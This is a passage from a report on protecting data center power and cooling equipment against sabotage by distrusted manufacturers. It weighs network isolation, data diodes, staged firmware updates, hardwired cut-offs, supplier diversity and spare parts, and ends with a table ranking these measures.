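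The objection is strong for phone networks, where the equipment has to stay connected to work. It is weaker for a UPS or a coolant pump, which can run for years with no outside connection. Isolation can therefore do more for a data center than it could for a phone company.

### Watching equipment in service

Monitoring can catch changes that happen after an inspection. Miller recommends recording how each device normally behaves and investigating unusual transmissions, unexplained restarts or clock drift. The UK National Cyber Security Centre points out that industrial networks suit this method because their processes are repetitive. For example, if a pump controller sends the same few readings every minute, a connection to a new address would be unusual.

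Traffic monitoring can reveal when equipment is sending data out, as it did at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese firms built. Collins and Bronk cite a Le Monde report that in January 2017 technicians noticed unusually heavy traffic on the servers between midnight and 2 a.m. Investigators found that the servers were sending large amounts of data to Shanghai each night. An attacker's command to shut down a pump would be harder to notice, because it may be only a few bytes long.

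Monitoring tools should read network traffic without sending messages. Data Centre Solutions' *The OT Blind Spot in Data Centre Resilience* warns that probing live facility equipment too aggressively can make it unstable. Reading traffic cannot detect false readings that look normal, so critical equipment also needs a few sensors from another supplier, with their own wiring and display.

### Closing the manufacturer's connection

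Official advice on UPS units focuses on outside attackers. CISA and the Energy Department reported in *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* (2022) that attackers were getting into internet-connected units, often with default passwords. The agencies told owners to find every UPS, take its management interface off the internet and change the password. Owners who had to keep the interface online were to put it behind an encrypted connection with a second login step.

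These steps are cheap and worth taking, but they do not stop a manufacturer whose access the owner has approved. Control Global's *CISA finally issues guidance on cyber issues with Uninterruptible Power Supplies (UPSs)* also criticizes CISA's advice for omitting insecure sensors, power distribution units and protocols.

A separate facility network keeps a compromised chiller from reaching the servers, and dividing that network into zones keeps it from reaching other building equipment. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's example, a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. At a data center, this would prevent a humidity sensor from sending commands to a pump. This separation depends on the switches and firewalls between the zones, so those should not come from the supplier the owner distrusts.

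The UK National Cyber Security Centre wants equipment inside the site to start every connection, so that outsiders have no open port to attack. Under that rule alone, a device could still collect commands from its manufacturer's server. Miller's rule, which bars outbound internet access unless it is absolutely necessary, is stricter and better suited to distrusted equipment. An owner can follow both rules by letting devices contact only a gateway that the site controls.

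Some manufacturers need readings from their equipment to honor a warranty. Operators can send these safely through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data only one way, such as an optical fiber with a transmitter at the inner end and only a receiver at the outer end. The manufacturer can see a battery's temperature, for example, but cannot send a command back. The UK National Cyber Security Centre warns against adding a second diode in the other direction and letting software manage the exchange, because that restores a two-way connection.

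Owners can also remove a modem they know about, or just its SIM card. They should first find out whether a fire alarm or a battery warranty depends on the modem.

For each repair, the operator can open a connection through the gateway, watch and record the session, and close it afterward. A technician who visits in person needs similar supervision, because an infected laptop can carry malware past every firewall. These rules should cover whoever holds the service contract, not just the original seller. Idaho National Laboratory describes a battery site in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Chinese company Sungrow supplied parts and later took over maintenance under a long-term agreement.

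### Holding updates at the site

An operator that downloads updates to its own server can test each one before installing it. The reference site could update four UPS units at a time and wait two weeks between batches. If an update caused those four to fail in that time, the other 40 could carry the full load.

The 44 units would take 11 batches, so the last would get the update 20 weeks after the first. Until a unit is updated, hackers could exploit any flaw that the update fixes. Waiting is less risky for a site that has closed its outside connections, and the site can install the update faster if attackers are already using the flaw. A harmful function that stays inactive for more than 20 weeks would get through the trial and reach every unit.

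### What isolation cannot stop

A built-in cellular radio bypasses all these network controls. The UK National Cyber Security Centre warns that a radio link may be missing from a site's network diagrams but still form part of the network's edge. Metal shielding may block the signal from one cabinet, but it also blocks useful radios and can interfere with ventilation.

A timed function needs no connection at all, so only the measures that limit the damage would help against it.

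In a crisis, an operator may want to cut connections that it normally allows. On May 5, 2026, CISA announced CI Fortify, a voluntary program that asks infrastructure operators to prepare for this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, they should assume that they cannot trust vendors, phone companies or the internet, and that attackers are already inside their control networks. In July, CISA and Australia's cybersecurity agency published a guide to disconnecting vital systems (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2026).

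WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* suggests that water utilities map every outside connection, test isolation in stages and keep a paper copy of the plan. Data center operators could do the same. The pumps don't need the internet, so staff could disconnect the facility network for a day, while keeping customers online, and see what stops working. They might find that the cooling console needs a login server in another building.

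### Hardwired protection and manual operation

Hardwired protection works against both radio commands and timed faults, as long as it comes from another supplier and does not depend on a digital controller.

Idaho National Laboratory promotes a method called cyber-informed engineering for choosing this protection. Designers begin with the worst physical result that misused software could cause, then add something to prevent it. For a battery, that might be a separate voltage cut-off. For liquid cooling, a simple flow switch could start a standby pump with its own power supply and no connection to the main controller. The pump would have to start automatically because the chips could overheat within seconds.

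Operators are sometimes better off without software control. For critical transformers, Miller suggests allowing only manual control of the tap changer, which would prevent remote misuse but require staff to correct the voltage themselves. A battery-management system needs its software, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery & Energy Storage Systems* notes that owners can isolate it from outside communication. It can still protect the cells when isolated.

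Manual operation shortens an outage but seldom prevents one. Suppose a trained team takes five minutes to put one UPS into maintenance bypass. One team would need 3 hours and 40 minutes for all 44, while four teams would need 55 minutes. Using the earlier figure of $210,000 an hour for idle computing, the extra teams would save about $580,000. Staff have to practice because throwing the switches in the wrong order can damage equipment or injure someone.

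### Equipment from several manufacturers

Spare units protect a site well against independent failures. If each of the 44 UPS units has a 1% chance of being out of order at any moment, the chance that more than four are out at once is about 1 in 13,000. But if one bad update can stop all 44, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of such an update, however many spares the owner buys.

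Using several manufacturers breaks this link, at a price. If *k* manufacturers each supply an equal share, and the site must carry its full load after losing all the units from one of them, it needs

40 × *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) units.

Using two manufacturers would require 80 units, using three would require 60 and using five would require 50. The two-manufacturer design matches what the American Security Project describes as fully fault-tolerant, which duplicates the whole system. The building's wiring must also let each group of units take over another's load.

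A training site could choose a cheaper version with 22 units from each of two manufacturers. If it lost all the units from one manufacturer, the others could still power 55% of the computers. The owner could restart part of the training run while staff restored the rest.

Mixing brands helps only if they don't share firmware or a console. Each extra manufacturer also means more firmware to check and more parts to stock. Identical units can share a flaw wherever they are made, so a mix that includes some Chinese units may be safer against ordinary hacking than a fleet of identical American ones.

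### Spare transformers, pumps and controllers

Of these measures, only spares help much if China stops selling parts. They also shorten the outage after sabotage. A spare large transformer can cut the wait for a replacement from years to the weeks it takes to move, install and test it.

Suppose the spare costs $5 million. A six-month outage costs up to $920 million in computing, so the purchase is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an outage over the transformer's life by about

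5 ÷ 920 ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

A spare is easier to justify because the owner may need it after an ordinary fault as well as after sabotage. It must match the site's voltages and connections, and ordering it with the original equipment avoids a second long wait.

Pumps and controllers cost far less. Staff should store spare controllers disconnected, with a copy of firmware they have tested. They should find the cause of a failure before connecting a replacement, because the same harmful command could disable the replacement too. Some spares should come from other manufacturers, since one from the same manufacturer might contain the same timed fault.

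### What to do first

Replacing all the Chinese equipment at an existing site is seldom the best first step. Idaho National Laboratory calls wholesale replacement of grid batteries unrealistic because of the cost, labor and downtime. It points to the US program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from phone networks, which was underfunded by more than $3 billion in 2024. A single data center is a much smaller job, but the same obstacles apply.

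Operators should spend first on equipment whose software can stop the whole site. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) says buyers often worry about where battery cells come from because cells are expensive, and overlook the cheaper digital controls that pose more of a cyber risk. In a data center, the UPS units, coolant distribution units and building console therefore come before the smaller transformers.

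No one has measured how much each safeguard reduces the risk, so the order in this table is a judgment based on cost, effect and the weaknesses already described.

| Measure | Cost at an existing site | Order at an existing site | Order at a new site | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close outside connections, supervise maintenance | Low | 1 | 1 | Built-in radios, timed functions |
| Hold updates and install them in batches | Low | 2 | 2 | Functions that wait out the trial |
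| Practice manual operation and isolation | Low | 3 | 8 | Computers stay off until staff act |
| Add independent cut-offs and standby pumps | Medium | 4 | 3 | Cut-offs can still cause an outage |
| Stock spare pumps and controllers | Medium | 5 | 5 | May share the original's fault |
| Monitor traffic, add independent sensors | Medium | 6 | 9 | Short commands, built-in radios |
| Open samples and scan for radios | Medium | 7 | 7 | Later shipments and updates |
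| Buy a spare large transformer | High | 8 | 6 | Takes weeks to install |
| Use several manufacturers | Very high | 9 | 4 | Shared parts or console |

Operators of an existing site can begin the first three measures within weeks, mostly with their own staff. Adding a second manufacturer comes last because it may mean rewiring the building and scrapping working equipment. The owner can make the change gradually by choosing a different supplier whenever a group of units wears out.

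At a new site, supplier diversity comes earlier because the owner has to buy the equipment anyway and can design the wiring around it. Practice and monitoring come last only because they can't start until the building is running.

A new owner can also put the most important protections in the contract, before the seller has been paid. The contract could ban undocumented radios and standing remote access, require the seller to deliver updates as files the owner can test, and give the owner the right to open any unit. Idaho National Laboratory has published sample terms for buying battery systems, which a data center owner could adapt.

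Avoiding Chinese controls is also easier before construction. Some power companies have started avoiding them. Florida Power & Light, the state's largest electricity supplier, has begun buying inverters from outside China, according to the American Security Project. Chinese controls are harder to avoid in battery systems, because manufacturers often design the cells, the battery-management system and the inverter controls to work only with each other. Idaho National Laboratory wants standards that would let owners combine foreign cells with controls from a supplier they trust.
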